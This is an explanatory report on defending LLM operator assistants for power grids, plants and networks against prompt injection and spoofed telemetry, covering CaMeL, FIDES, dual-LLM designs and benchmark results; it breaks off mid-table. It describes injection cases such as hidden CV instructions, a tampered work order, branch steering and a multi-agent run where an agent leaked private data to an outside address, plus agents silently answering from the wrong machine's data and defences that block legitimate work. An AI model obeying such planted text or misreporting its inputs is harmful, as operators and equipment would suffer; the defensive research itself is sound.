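# Prompt isolation, structured output validation and provenance tracking as defences for LLM operator assistants

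## Operator assistants and the two ways input can mislead them

An operator assistant uses a large language model (LLM) to help staff supervise a physical or computer system, either by advising them or by preparing actions. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. The assistant reads the alarms, measurements, logs and documents that a power grid, a plant or a computer network produces, and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Such assistants are beginning to be used outside the laboratory. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes part of one that runs at two gas power plants.

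An operator assistant can be manipulated through the material it reads. Someone who can write into a log or a maintenance ticket, or falsify a measurement, may change what the assistant recommends without touching the controls. Engineers have proposed prompt isolation, structured output validation and provenance tracking as defences. Each acts at a different point between the instrument and the decision, so the report must first describe the path that information takes.

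### From a sensor to a control decision

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory facility at Texas A&M University that imitates a small modular reactor, a compact type of nuclear plant. Instead of nuclear fuel, it uses four electric heaters with a combined power of 15.7 kW to warm the fluid in the first of three connected pipe loops. A motor moves a dummy control rod in and out.

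Thermocouples, flow meters and pressure gauges send their signals to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that samples them ten times a second and keeps the essential safety interlocks. A server publishes the values over OPC-UA, a common industrial communication protocol. Another program collects the values, calculates a few totals and converts everything into labelled text. For example, it labels each of five temperatures with the sensor's location, such as the inlet or outlet. It then adds the operator's typed question and predictions from a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real facility. All of this goes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with standing instructions that include the temperature limits (80°C for the coolant, 200°C for the heaters). The answer appears on a dashboard.

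In the published trial, the facility was idle with the rod fully inserted, and the operator asked about raising electrical output to 1.89 kW. The digital twin predicted that this would take 5.33 kW of heating and a rod position of 65.91%. GPT-4o used both figures, recommending that the operator move the rod gradually to around 65.91% to reach approximately 5.33 kW while watching the temperature limits. The heating power actually needed was 5.00 kW, so the twin's prediction was 6.6% too high. GPT-4o repeated this error without any attack on the system, because the text it received was its only information about the plant.

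A recommendation comes one step before a control decision, which is a choice by a person or software that changes the state of the supervised system. In the testbed, a person makes that choice. The team connected no tools (functions a model can call to act outside the conversation) to GPT-4o, although their workflow diagram includes a dashed line along which commands could travel back to the equipment.

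Assistants that act differ from assistants that only advise in whether that line is live, and there are stages in between. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the actions that industrial LLMs propose, distinguishes three levels. An advisory system may explain, set priorities and suggest checks. A supervised system may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve. A constrained autonomous system may propose actions from a fixed vocabulary and within a fixed operating range, with safety gates as hard limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly distinguishes machine recommendations that a human vets and carries out from machine decisions that a human supervises. The second kind is already familiar in computer operations. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues) studies LLM agents that interpret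 telemetry (the measurements, alarms, logs and traces that a system reports about itself) and correct faults with minimal human intervention.

Keeping a person in charge of the final step removes only some of the risk. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) considers an assistant for security analysts that has no tools and only labels events, writes summaries and recommends remedies. If an attacker gets a malicious event labelled benign or left out of the summary, the analyst may respond late or not at all. An operator who relies on a summary will find it hard to notice what is missing from it.

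### Injected instructions and false readings

Two quite different things can go wrong with the text that reaches the model, and discussions of AI security often run them together.

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material that the model reads while working, so that it follows them instead of its task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. The trick works because developers join their own instructions and the untrusted text into a single prompt, and the model, which only predicts the next piece of text, enforces no boundary between them. Programmers were able to fix SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases, because a database engine can handle commands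 and data separately. David C doubts that LLMs will ever have an equivalent fix.

An attacker can reach an operator assistant through the ordinary data it reads. The attacker in *Poisoning the Watchtower* has no password and no access to the internal network. He sends traffic to a public server, the server logs it, and the assistant later reads the log. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026), a study of LLM commands to power grids, lists equipment descriptions, vendor documents, tickets, alarm annotations and compromised retrieval records as the untrusted channels in a control centre.

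Spoofed telemetry, meaning reports made to look genuine that misstate the condition of the system, is older than LLMs. MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, explains that an attacker can report that all is normal to hide something, or report errors that do not exist to draw staff away from the real problem. MITRE's example is the Maroochy water breach in Australia, in which the attacker used a two-way radio to send false data and instructions to pumping stations and the central computer.

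A false reading need not contain any command. It can mislead a person, a conventional alarm program and an LLM alike, because even correct reasoning from wrong evidence can lead to a wrong conclusion. Even a perfect separation of commands from data would not prevent this. Further evidence helps. MITRE recommends that devices authenticate their messages and that monitoring systems compare a reported value with an independent measurement. Checking only whether a reading is plausible is a weak defence. When Lim and colleagues fed their assistant anomalous data, such as negative flow rates, GPT-4o flagged them, but a competent forger would send values that look right. In their survey *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) warn that generative models can now produce sensor inputs consistent enough with physics to pass standard anomaly detectors.

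*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) identifies a case between these two threats. The attacker's text imitates trusted data, such as the name of a message's sender, and contains no instruction. The model accepts the imitation as genuine, and the assistant continues its user's task using facts that the attacker chose. The forgery corrupts the evidence as a false reading would, but it also exploits the model's loose reading of text, as an injected instruction does. A conventional program would parse the same record correctly.

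In their measurements with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, and a range of added defences, instruction attacks succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and attacks with disguised data up to 50%. The tasks were office work such as email and banking, so the percentages do not transfer to a control room. But they show that a system can resist injected commands almost completely and still accept false data.

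### Where each measure acts

Prompt isolation keeps untrusted text apart from trusted instructions. It is applied when records enter the model's context, which is the text the model reads when it answers. In the weaker form, developers mark the untrusted text, for example with tags, and tell or train the model to treat everything inside as data. David C thinks such marking only makes attacks harder, because the underlying technology does not itself distinguish data from instructions. The stronger form uses two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns a summary or a value, but cannot call any tools. The main model selects the actions and never sees the raw text, so an instruction hidden in a log reaches only the model that cannot act on it. The returned value may still be false, as Choi and colleagues point out, and the main model will use it.

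Structured output validation checks the model's answer before it reaches a person or another system. The model must put its proposal in a fixed format, and a program rejects any proposal with a missing field, an unknown device or a number outside its permitted range. Rafy's format for grid commands allows only four actions: changing a generator's output, opening a branch, cutting off some load, and doing nothing. Because the program checks only the finished proposal, it works the same way whatever text influenced the model, but it cannot determine what the command would do to the equipment. That requires a consequence check, which calculates the physical effect before anyone releases the action. Misra and colleagues' framework has separate gates for the completeness of the record and for physical consequences, and it rejects an action that fails either gate, however good the action looks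 otherwise.

Provenance tracking labels each piece of data with its origin on arrival, carries the label over to anything the model derives from it, and checks the label before an action uses the result. A rule might allow a supplier's document to appear in a summary but forbid it from supplying the target of a switching command. Misra and colleagues argue that trust in a piece of evidence should depend on its source, which its wording cannot establish, since a model or an attacker can describe anything as trustworthy. However, Choi and colleagues consider sufficiently detailed rules difficult to write for assistants with many tools. Labels also don't show whether a reading is true, so a sensor under an attacker's control can produce false values with an authentic label.

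### A tampered work order

Rafy gives an example to which all of these measures apply. The assistant receives a tampered work order to open a heavily loaded branch of the grid in order to clear a diagnostic code. A branch is a line or transformer that connects two points, and opening it means disconnecting it. The power it carried then shifts to other routes and may overload them. If no other route exists, part of the network becomes an island, cut off from the rest. Rafy uses the example to introduce a grid simulation, but one can also reason through how each measure applies without running one.

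Prompt isolation could detect, or at least neutralise, a sentence in the work order that is unrelated to the job. It is less effective against a wrong detail in the job itself, such as the branch number. A work order contains legitimate instructions, and an operator who asks the assistant to prepare the switching for it wants the assistant to use the branch number it gives. If that number is wrong, the quarantined model in a two-model design would extract it and the main model would place it in a command, even though the separation between the models remained intact.

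Format validation would reject a branch that does not exist or an action outside the permitted list, but the tampered order asks for a real branch and a permitted action, so the command passes. Stricter rules about the wording of commands cannot fix this, because the same command may be right one day and dangerous another. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) proves this. Suppose a command *c* is safe in one of two machine states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and unsafe in the other. A check given only *c* has the same input in both states, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. Guessing does not help, because if the check gives the answer that fits *s*₁ with probability *q*, it gives the answer that fits *s*₂ with probability 1 − *q*, and the expected number of correct answers across the two states is *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1.

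Their example is an order to run a machine at 100 revolutions per minute, which is acceptable when the safety light curtain is clear and forbidden when something is blocking it. They tested four small open-weight models on 15 pairs of cases like this. Without the machine's state, none could reliably tell the two cases apart, even with the safety rules in the prompt. With the state added, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. The proof holds for any model, but the scores apply only to these four and to a small test the researchers wrote themselves. The model that got none right shows that a model can have the information it needs and still decide wrongly. A plain program that applied the rules got all 15 pairs right, as expected, because the same rules defined the right answers.

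Provenance tracking could detect that the branch number came from a work order rather than the operator, and hold the command until a person confirms it. The label gives grounds for suspicion if the order came from outside the company. But if the attacker altered the order inside the company's own maintenance system, the label names a source that the rules probably treat as trusted, unless the system also records who made each change. A rule that stops every command based on a work order would also stop the genuine ones.

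A consequence check could catch the command by calculating the flows after the switch and finding the overload or the island, but its result is only as accurate as its grid data. Suppose the work order is genuine but false measurements make the branch appear lightly loaded. Prompt isolation then has no instruction to contain, the format is correct, the provenance labels name the usual instruments, and the check calculates from the false values that the switch is harmless. An experienced operator looking at the same screen might well agree.

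### How studies score attacks and defences

Most experiments report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that reach the goal the study defined. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of how to test LLM agents against injection, defines a function Φ that equals 1 if the agent completes the attacker's task in an attacked run and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate is the average of Φ over all attacked runs. *PIPETTE* separately scores the user's task for the same run. An agent can complete both tasks in one run, which is worrying for an operator because the work gets done and nothing looks wrong.

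The attack success rate depends heavily on what counts as success. *NRT-Bench* (2026), which tests LLM operators in a simulated nuclear control room, does not count blocked actions, triggered alarms or merely degraded safety functions as successes for the attacker. It logs these events separately and also records, as a baseline, the unsafe actions that the operators take when nobody is attacking. A study that counted every alarm would report a much higher rate for the same behaviour, so rates from different studies are seldom directly comparable.

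A defence can bring the attack success rate to zero by refusing everything, so evaluations also need to measure utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with the defence in place. When Choi and colleagues stripped suspicious characters from the input, the success rate of attacks on one common data format fell from between 31% and 43% to 3% or less, but the share of ordinary questions that the models answered correctly also fell, from above 81% to around 70%. For a check that approves or rejects single actions, the corresponding fault is a false block, the rejection of a safe action.

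Simple accuracy can hide this fault. In the test by Taukoor and colleagues, 33 of 50 cases called for a refusal. One model, seeing only the command text, refused everything and scored 66%, while another allowed everything and scored 34%. Neither distinguished any safe case from its unsafe counterpart. In a plant, blocking a necessary action can be as dangerous as taking a wrong one. Misra and colleagues accept "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as proper answers when evidence or authority is lacking, but they also check for unsafe delay.

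A defence's test results also depend on whether the attacker knew about it. A static attack is fixed in advance, often as part of a published collection, while an adaptive attack is designed or revised against the particular defence under test. The 935 instruction attacks that almost all failed in the experiments of Choi and colleagues came from an existing benchmark, so their low success rate measures resistance to known attacks. David C observes that an attack can be rephrased in endless ways, and that a real attacker will probably have to refine one over several attempts. *NRT-Bench* allows for this by showing the attacker, after each message, whether a safeguard blocked it and which one. A low attack success rate on a static set is therefore best read as a minimum, since a determined attacker may do considerably better.

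## What prompt isolation guarantees by design

Prompt isolation is meant to give an LLM what most software already has, a dependable boundary between the instructions it carries out and the data it works on. A boundary inside a single prompt can only make attacks less likely to succeed. Separating two models with different powers can rule out some attacks altogether, though many threats to a control room remain.

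### Why a model has no boundary of its own

In an SQL injection attack, someone enters a database command where a program expects an ordinary value, and the database runs it. Programmers stopped this with parameterised queries. Suppose a program looks up alarms by pump name. It first sends the database a query with an empty slot for the name, and the database works out the query's structure before it receives the name. The database then compares whatever is in the slot with the names of pumps, so a command entered there matches no pump. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, find that a fixed structure likewise worked against several older weaknesses where attempts to recognise malicious input had failed.

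That cure needs a grammar like SQL's, which lets the database determine which words belong to the command and which to the data. Natural language has no rule for separating the two. A developer can write a prompt with a slot for data, but the model receives the completed prompt as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and any of them can affect what it produces next. The developer can't stop the model from interpreting the slot's contents either, because the task requires it. An assistant that summarises a maintenance ticket has to understand a sentence telling the crew to isolate a pump, and the same ability allows it to act on that sentence. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which current models kept no usable separation between instructions and data, and neither prompting nor further training reliably produced one.

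David C therefore prefers to compare an LLM to a "confused deputy", a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs inherently confusable and advises designers to limit the damage a confused model can do.

### Marking untrusted text and training models to respect the marks

The weaker form of isolation marks untrusted text inside a single prompt. Developers can put delimiters around the text, state that a field is untrusted, or use role tags in the model's input format, which label each part as the developer's instructions, the user's request or the output of a tool. Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique from 2024, marks or encodes the untrusted text to make its origin clearer to the model. Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text. StruQ (2024) and the later SecAlign train the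 model further so that it tends to follow the trusted part of the input and ignore commands in the rest.

Developers can often add these measures to an existing system without rebuilding it. But the measures generally rely on behaviour the model has learned, so they offer no hard guarantee, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise treats delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

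*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggests that role tags fail because a model may assign authority to text based on how it reads, whatever the tag says. In the study's experiments, text gained authority by imitating the style of a model's own reasoning, and three frontier models complied with requests they otherwise had no reason to grant. The degree of confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. If this explanation is right, a model could give a log entry that reads like a note from the shift supervisor some of the supervisor's authority, even inside a tag that marks it as tool output.

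Lowering the odds of a successful attack helps against a careless attacker, but less against one who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A defence that stops 99% of attempts therefore gives an attacker with 100 tries a 63% chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure is only illustrative, but anyone who can send traffic to a logged server can try many times with little effort. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, accordingly calls 99% a failing grade in application security. Attackers who tailored their text to Spotlighting, StruQ and SecAlign later defeated all three.

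### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed the stronger form, in which only a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text. The main model, which Willison calls the privileged model, receives the user's request and can call tools. A controller, written as ordinary software, carries out the tool calls and passes values between the two models.

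Suppose an operator asks for a summary of the latest maintenance ticket:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest ticket. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the ticket's text and sends the text to the quarantined model.
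4. The quarantined model returns a summary. The controller stores it as VAR2 and reports that it is ready.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2, and the summary appears on the operator's screen.

The privileged model never receives the text of the ticket or the summary. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model must choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model.

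Peters-Gill and colleagues formalize the resulting guarantee as control-flow integrity. A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools the system calls and in what order, given the values that earlier calls return. A system has control-flow integrity if it always stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may affect which branch of the plan the system follows, but cannot add a branch.

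The guarantee does not cover the values themselves. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined Willison's design in 2025, using the example of a user who asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in the meeting notes. The plan stays correct, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The tampered work order from Rafy's grid study works the same way, with a branch number in place of the address.

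In 2023, Willison called the design "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model wastes the whole effort. It also assumes that users' own requests are safe, an assumption that fails if someone persuades them to paste in hostile text.

### Patterns that trade freedom for safety

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) include the two-model design among the six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. The patterns share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They consider a general-purpose agent unlikely to meet this standard with current models, so each pattern limits what the agent can do.

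| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, because the model does not read them |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | The content of those calls, such as the body of an email |
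| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | The value for that document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles the quarantined model's results by name only | The results themselves |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program that calls tools and quarantined models | The values that pass through the program |
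| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query or action | The query or action already chosen |

The paper applies the patterns to ten imagined applications. One of these, an agent that answers questions from a database, resembles an assistant working with plant records. In the safer version, the model writes a query and some analysis code but never reads the results, so text planted in the database cannot influence it. However, the model also can't notice when the results fail to answer the question and try a better query. Another case shows that the safety of a fixed plan depends on the tools it uses. A planted instruction could still cause an assistant restricted to finding and moving files to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

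### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the most developed version of the idea. Its privileged model receives only the user's request and writes the entire plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and specifies the type of answer it must return, such as an email address.

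To deal with the altered address, the interpreter also tracks which values it derived from which others. It tags each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before every tool call, a short function called a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. One policy for a banking assistant allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source. If an address came from an email, the system can ask the user to approve the message before sending it.

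CaMeL therefore guarantees that the attacker cannot add steps to the plan and that no tool call runs if it violates the policies. Both guarantees depend on conditions that an operator assistant might not meet.

The user's request must be trustworthy, and so must any tool whose output the designers decide to trust. Somebody also has to write the policies, which takes expertise in the particular field, and no method derives them automatically (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026). *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a study of CaMeL's use in companies, lists "policy sprawl" and delay among the practical problems. The privileged model has to write code to process a tool's output without seeing that output, so it must know the format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add full descriptions of the output to every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably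 well.

The interpreter's record must also be complete, but sometimes it isn't. Garby and colleagues, whose critique Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss, found that a value can keep a trusted label even when an untrusted condition determined it. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels (indirect routes for leaking information), one of which used errors that an attacker could provoke.

Larger systems often divide work among several agents, and protecting each agent separately does not guarantee that the whole system is secure. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and planted an instruction in a database that one of them read. The coordinating agent correctly handled the text as data, then included it in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the request as coming from its user and sent private data to an outside address. The researchers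 prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents loses control-flow integrity if even one tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy is a separate channel for data between agents, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction containing a tool's output.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an office assistant. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four areas (office work, Slack messages, banking and travel) and 35 goals that attackers pursue by planting text in the tools' output. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no injection succeeded within the threat model its designers set. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended system.

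Not every later test has found the loss of utility to be modest. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran the 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, CaMeL completed 49. CaMeL and the researchers' extension of it both blocked 17 legitimate tasks because the plan broke a security policy. In everyday use, these blocks would become requests for the user's approval. Another 22 tasks failed under both systems because the model's plan was wrong, so a stronger model would probably do better. The run also had no undefended agent for comparison.

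AgentDojo's attacks have also become too weak to test recent models well. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark to teams of agents and ran 949 attacked cases on each of five models. With CaMeL on each agent, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%, and with the separate data channel it fell to zero. Most of the improvement came from two older models. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while the newer GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no added defence. The researchers had switched off all of CaMeL's policies, so the results show the effect of the fixed plan alone.

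*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) added harder, newly generated attacks to the benchmark. They succeeded against an undefended agent 17.5% of the time and against CaMeL 2.5% of the time, the lowest rate of any defence tested. SecAlign, the trained model, did no better than the undefended agent. But CaMeL's utility was only 27.5%, whereas PromptArmor, which uses an LLM to screen the input, retained 90% with an attack success rate of 7.5%. These figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL's rate may represent a single successful attack. The difference in utility is too large to be explained by the small sample.

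### When the readings must decide the action

Office tasks suit a plan fixed in advance, because the user usually knows at the start what needs doing. An operator diagnosing why a pump tripped, however, does not know which check to make next until the previous one returns a result. An assistant is useful for diagnosis only if the telemetry can influence its choice of action.

A plan can allow for some of what the planner cannot foresee by including branches, such as checking the bearing temperature if the vibration is high and the power supply otherwise. Many written operating procedures already have this form. Foerster and colleagues tested how well branching works for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the planner also cannot see what it will encounter. Plans averaged 3.7 branches and 4.9 tool calls for AgentDojo, compared with 39.7 branches and 41.1 calls for the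 screen tasks. About half of each screen-task plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation, the isolated version solved 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five. The researchers were encouraged that planning ahead worked at all, but an operator dealing with a live fault may not have the chance to make five attempts.

Branches cover only the cases the planner included in advance. If the right sequence of steps appears only in the untrusted data, the planner cannot produce it without reading that data, which would break the isolation. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation. Fides, another two-model system, calls the planner again after every step but has the same limitation because it still hides the returned values from the planner. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, Fides increased token use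 almost thirtyfold, compared with less than twofold for CaMeL.

The most relevant evidence for plant work comes from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks such as finding which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. A coordinating agent delegates the work to four specialist agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the five models on these tasks with no attacks. Adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was smaller, at 13.4 points, for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

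Most failures across the two benchmarks occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a result came back. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a specialist could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates instead. The coordinating agent had already written its program, so it could carry on with the wrong data. Even without an attacker, an operator assistant that did this would give a confident answer about the wrong chiller.

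The branches also let an attacker influence the system with spoofed telemetry. If a plan isolates a pump when the pressure is low, someone who can falsify the pressure reading can have the pump isolated. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their experiments, advertisements disguised as cookie notices led the agent along a legitimate branch to a website the attacker had chosen. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or asking a second model to check, stopped only some versions of the attack. Control-flow integrity remains intact because the false input adds no step to the plan.

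### Harm without a tool call

An operator assistant that only advises may have no tool more dangerous than a search, in which case control-flow integrity is easy to achieve but adds little protection. In the maintenance ticket example, the last step shows the operator the quarantined model's summary, and an attacker who wrote part of the ticket may have influenced its content. Narisetty and colleagues point out that CaMeL explicitly does not aim to prevent this kind of harm, and they expect the gap to widen as people act on more text that agents produce.

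A fixed plan may also be a bad plan. Nikolaou and colleagues set up a simplified security operations centre in which an agent investigates alerts and can disconnect a computer from the network. They wrote seven unsafe plans, including one that disconnected the machine without approval and one that never disconnected it. A simplified version of CaMeL caught only the plan that used untrusted data as an argument, while the team's extension, which checks the order of steps before anything runs, caught all seven. This result was expected, because the team chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express.

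The follow-up test is more realistic. In one request, the user passed on a suspicion that a colleague had raised by phone, said time was short and told the agent to skip the approval. CaMeL's privileged model treats such a request as trusted, and the simplified version let the resulting plan through, so an attacker who can rush an operator into making such a request doesn't need to inject anything.

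### Approval, narrower tasks and their price

When an action has to depend on untrusted data, CaMeL asks the user to approve it. Operators already confirm important commands, so this fits their work better than it fits an office assistant's. However, frequent requests can make approval careless. Willison predicted in 2023 that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and the CaMeL paper acknowledges the danger of user fatigue. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. In a control room, requests would be most frequent during a disturbance, when the operator has the least time to consider them. If the operator relies on the assistant's summary to decide, the attacker may also have supplied the information that makes the action look safe. Approval offers real protection only if the operator checks the facts in a source other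 than the assistant, which uses up some of the time the assistant saved.

The other answer is to give the assistant a narrower job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine a medical chatbot that passes a patient's symptoms to a doctor. If the model must record the symptoms in a fixed form with no free text, it cannot pass on an injected instruction. In a plant, a quarantined model could read the log and return a fault type from a list, an equipment number and a severity. An attacker could still make it return the wrong fault type, but could not pass a sentence to the model that plans the response. However, the list must exist beforehand. A technician's note about an unfamiliar smell near a transformer would fit none of the categories, though an assistant that understands ordinary language ought to be most useful for unfamiliar problems.

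David C endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The logs of a public server can contain text from anyone on the internet, so under this rule an assistant that reads them could describe what it found but could not change anything. The operator would still need another way to check whether the description was true.

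## What provenance tracking guarantees by design

Provenance tracking records where each input came from and uses that record to lower the assistant's privileges to match its least trusted input. Ordinary software outside the model enforces this rule. The assistant can then choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, which a plan fixed in advance does not allow. The software blocks an action only when the origin of the assistant's information does not justify it.

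### Labels, step by step

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes prototypes for coding and business assistants, divides the method into three steps. First, the system labels every piece of data on arrival. An integrity label records how much the system trusts the source, and the simplest scheme has two values, trusted and untrusted. Second, software carries the labels along as the assistant combines data. Anything derived from several inputs takes the lowest integrity among them, so a shift summary based on nine instrument readings and one contractor's note is untrusted. Third, before each tool call, a policy engine compares the labels with the level the tool requires, and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

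*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines the second step using labels that form a lattice. A lattice is an ordered set in which any two labels have a least upper bound, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Trusted (T) is below untrusted (U) in this order, written T ⊑ U, so combining the two gives untrusted, written T ⊔ U = U.

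A finer label can list everyone who might have written the data. If A, B and C could have written one text, and B, C and D another, then any of the four may have shaped a text that joins them. Confidentiality labels list permitted readers instead, and only people on both texts' lists may read the joined text. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which applies confidentiality labels outside the model. In the paper's tests, FlowSeal kept leakage between 0 and 3.3% while completing 72.4% of harmless tasks.

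Labels become less precise when data passes through an LLM. In a conventional program, software can follow a number from one variable to the next. Nobody can reliably tell which words in a model's context shaped its answer, so Costa and colleagues give the answer the combined label of everything the model read. This approach is cautious and sometimes marks harmless output as untrusted.

### Biba's two rules

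Kenneth Biba worked out the underlying rules in a MITRE report for the US Air Force, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Every program and every piece of data has an integrity level. A program may not read data below its own level or write to anything above it. The read rule keeps lower-integrity data from affecting what a program does, and the write rule keeps a program from corrupting anything with a higher integrity level.

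The strict form of the first rule would stop an assistant from reading outside notes at all. Narisetty and colleagues therefore apply a milder form, which lets a program read low-level data but then lowers the program to that data's level.

Suppose an operator asks an assistant to summarise the maintenance notes on a cooling pump and then adjust the pump's speed. The assistant starts at the operator's level, which is high enough to change the speed. When it opens a note written by an outside contractor, the first rule lowers its level to the contractor's. It can still write the summary, which needs no higher level, but the second rule now prevents it from changing the speed, whatever the note says and whether or not the note influenced the model. Only an endorsement through a trusted channel, such as the operator confirming the change, can raise the level again.

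The rule does not depend on a note's wording, so clever phrasing does not help an attacker. It also means that a note written in good faith blocks the adjustment just as a malicious one does.

### How FIDES works

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, tries to keep this protection while losing less useful work. In a simple labelled assistant, the first untrusted result lowers the trust level of the whole conversation. When a tool returns data less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES prevents this by storing the data in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so the model might see a note's number and date but not its text. Willison's two-model design hides every result, whereas FIDES hides only those that would lower the trust level.

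The main model can pass a hidden variable to a tool by name, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it and store the answer in a new variable. The main model can also read the variable's contents, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

Some answers carry less risk than others. Costa and colleagues add the type of an answer to its label and order the types by how much information they can hold: yes or no, then a choice from a list, then free text. A policy can let the main model see an untrusted yes or no and still act, because an attacker can pass only one bit through it. In one of their examples, a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar entry:

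1. The assistant fetches the emails, and FIDES puts their text in a variable.
2. The quarantined model answers yes or no to whether they contain a meeting request.
3. The main model opens that answer.
4. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details in a fixed format, which go into a second variable.
5. The main model passes the second variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

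An operator assistant could treat a maintenance note the same way, asking whether it reports a leak and then extracting the equipment number. This restores some of the flexibility a fixed plan lacks. But it also allows branch steering, since a single manipulated yes-or-no answer can do damage if it decides whether to stop a pump.

Whether a tool can use the equipment number depends on the policy. Under the strict policy, a consequential action runs only if both the decision to call the tool and all the values passed to it are trusted, which would rule out a number taken from the note. A looser policy for a messaging tool could require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message. A separate confidentiality policy checks that everyone who would receive the information is allowed to read it.

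### What FIDES costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo office tasks with GPT-4o, using a fixed attack whose author knows the assistant's tools. After removing cases that the benchmark misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks against an undefended assistant, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. No attacks succeeded against a simple labelled assistant with the same checks either, so the checks provide the security. The hidden variables in FIDES let the assistant complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise block.

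| Tasks completed without an attack | No defence | Labels and checks only | FIDES with checks |
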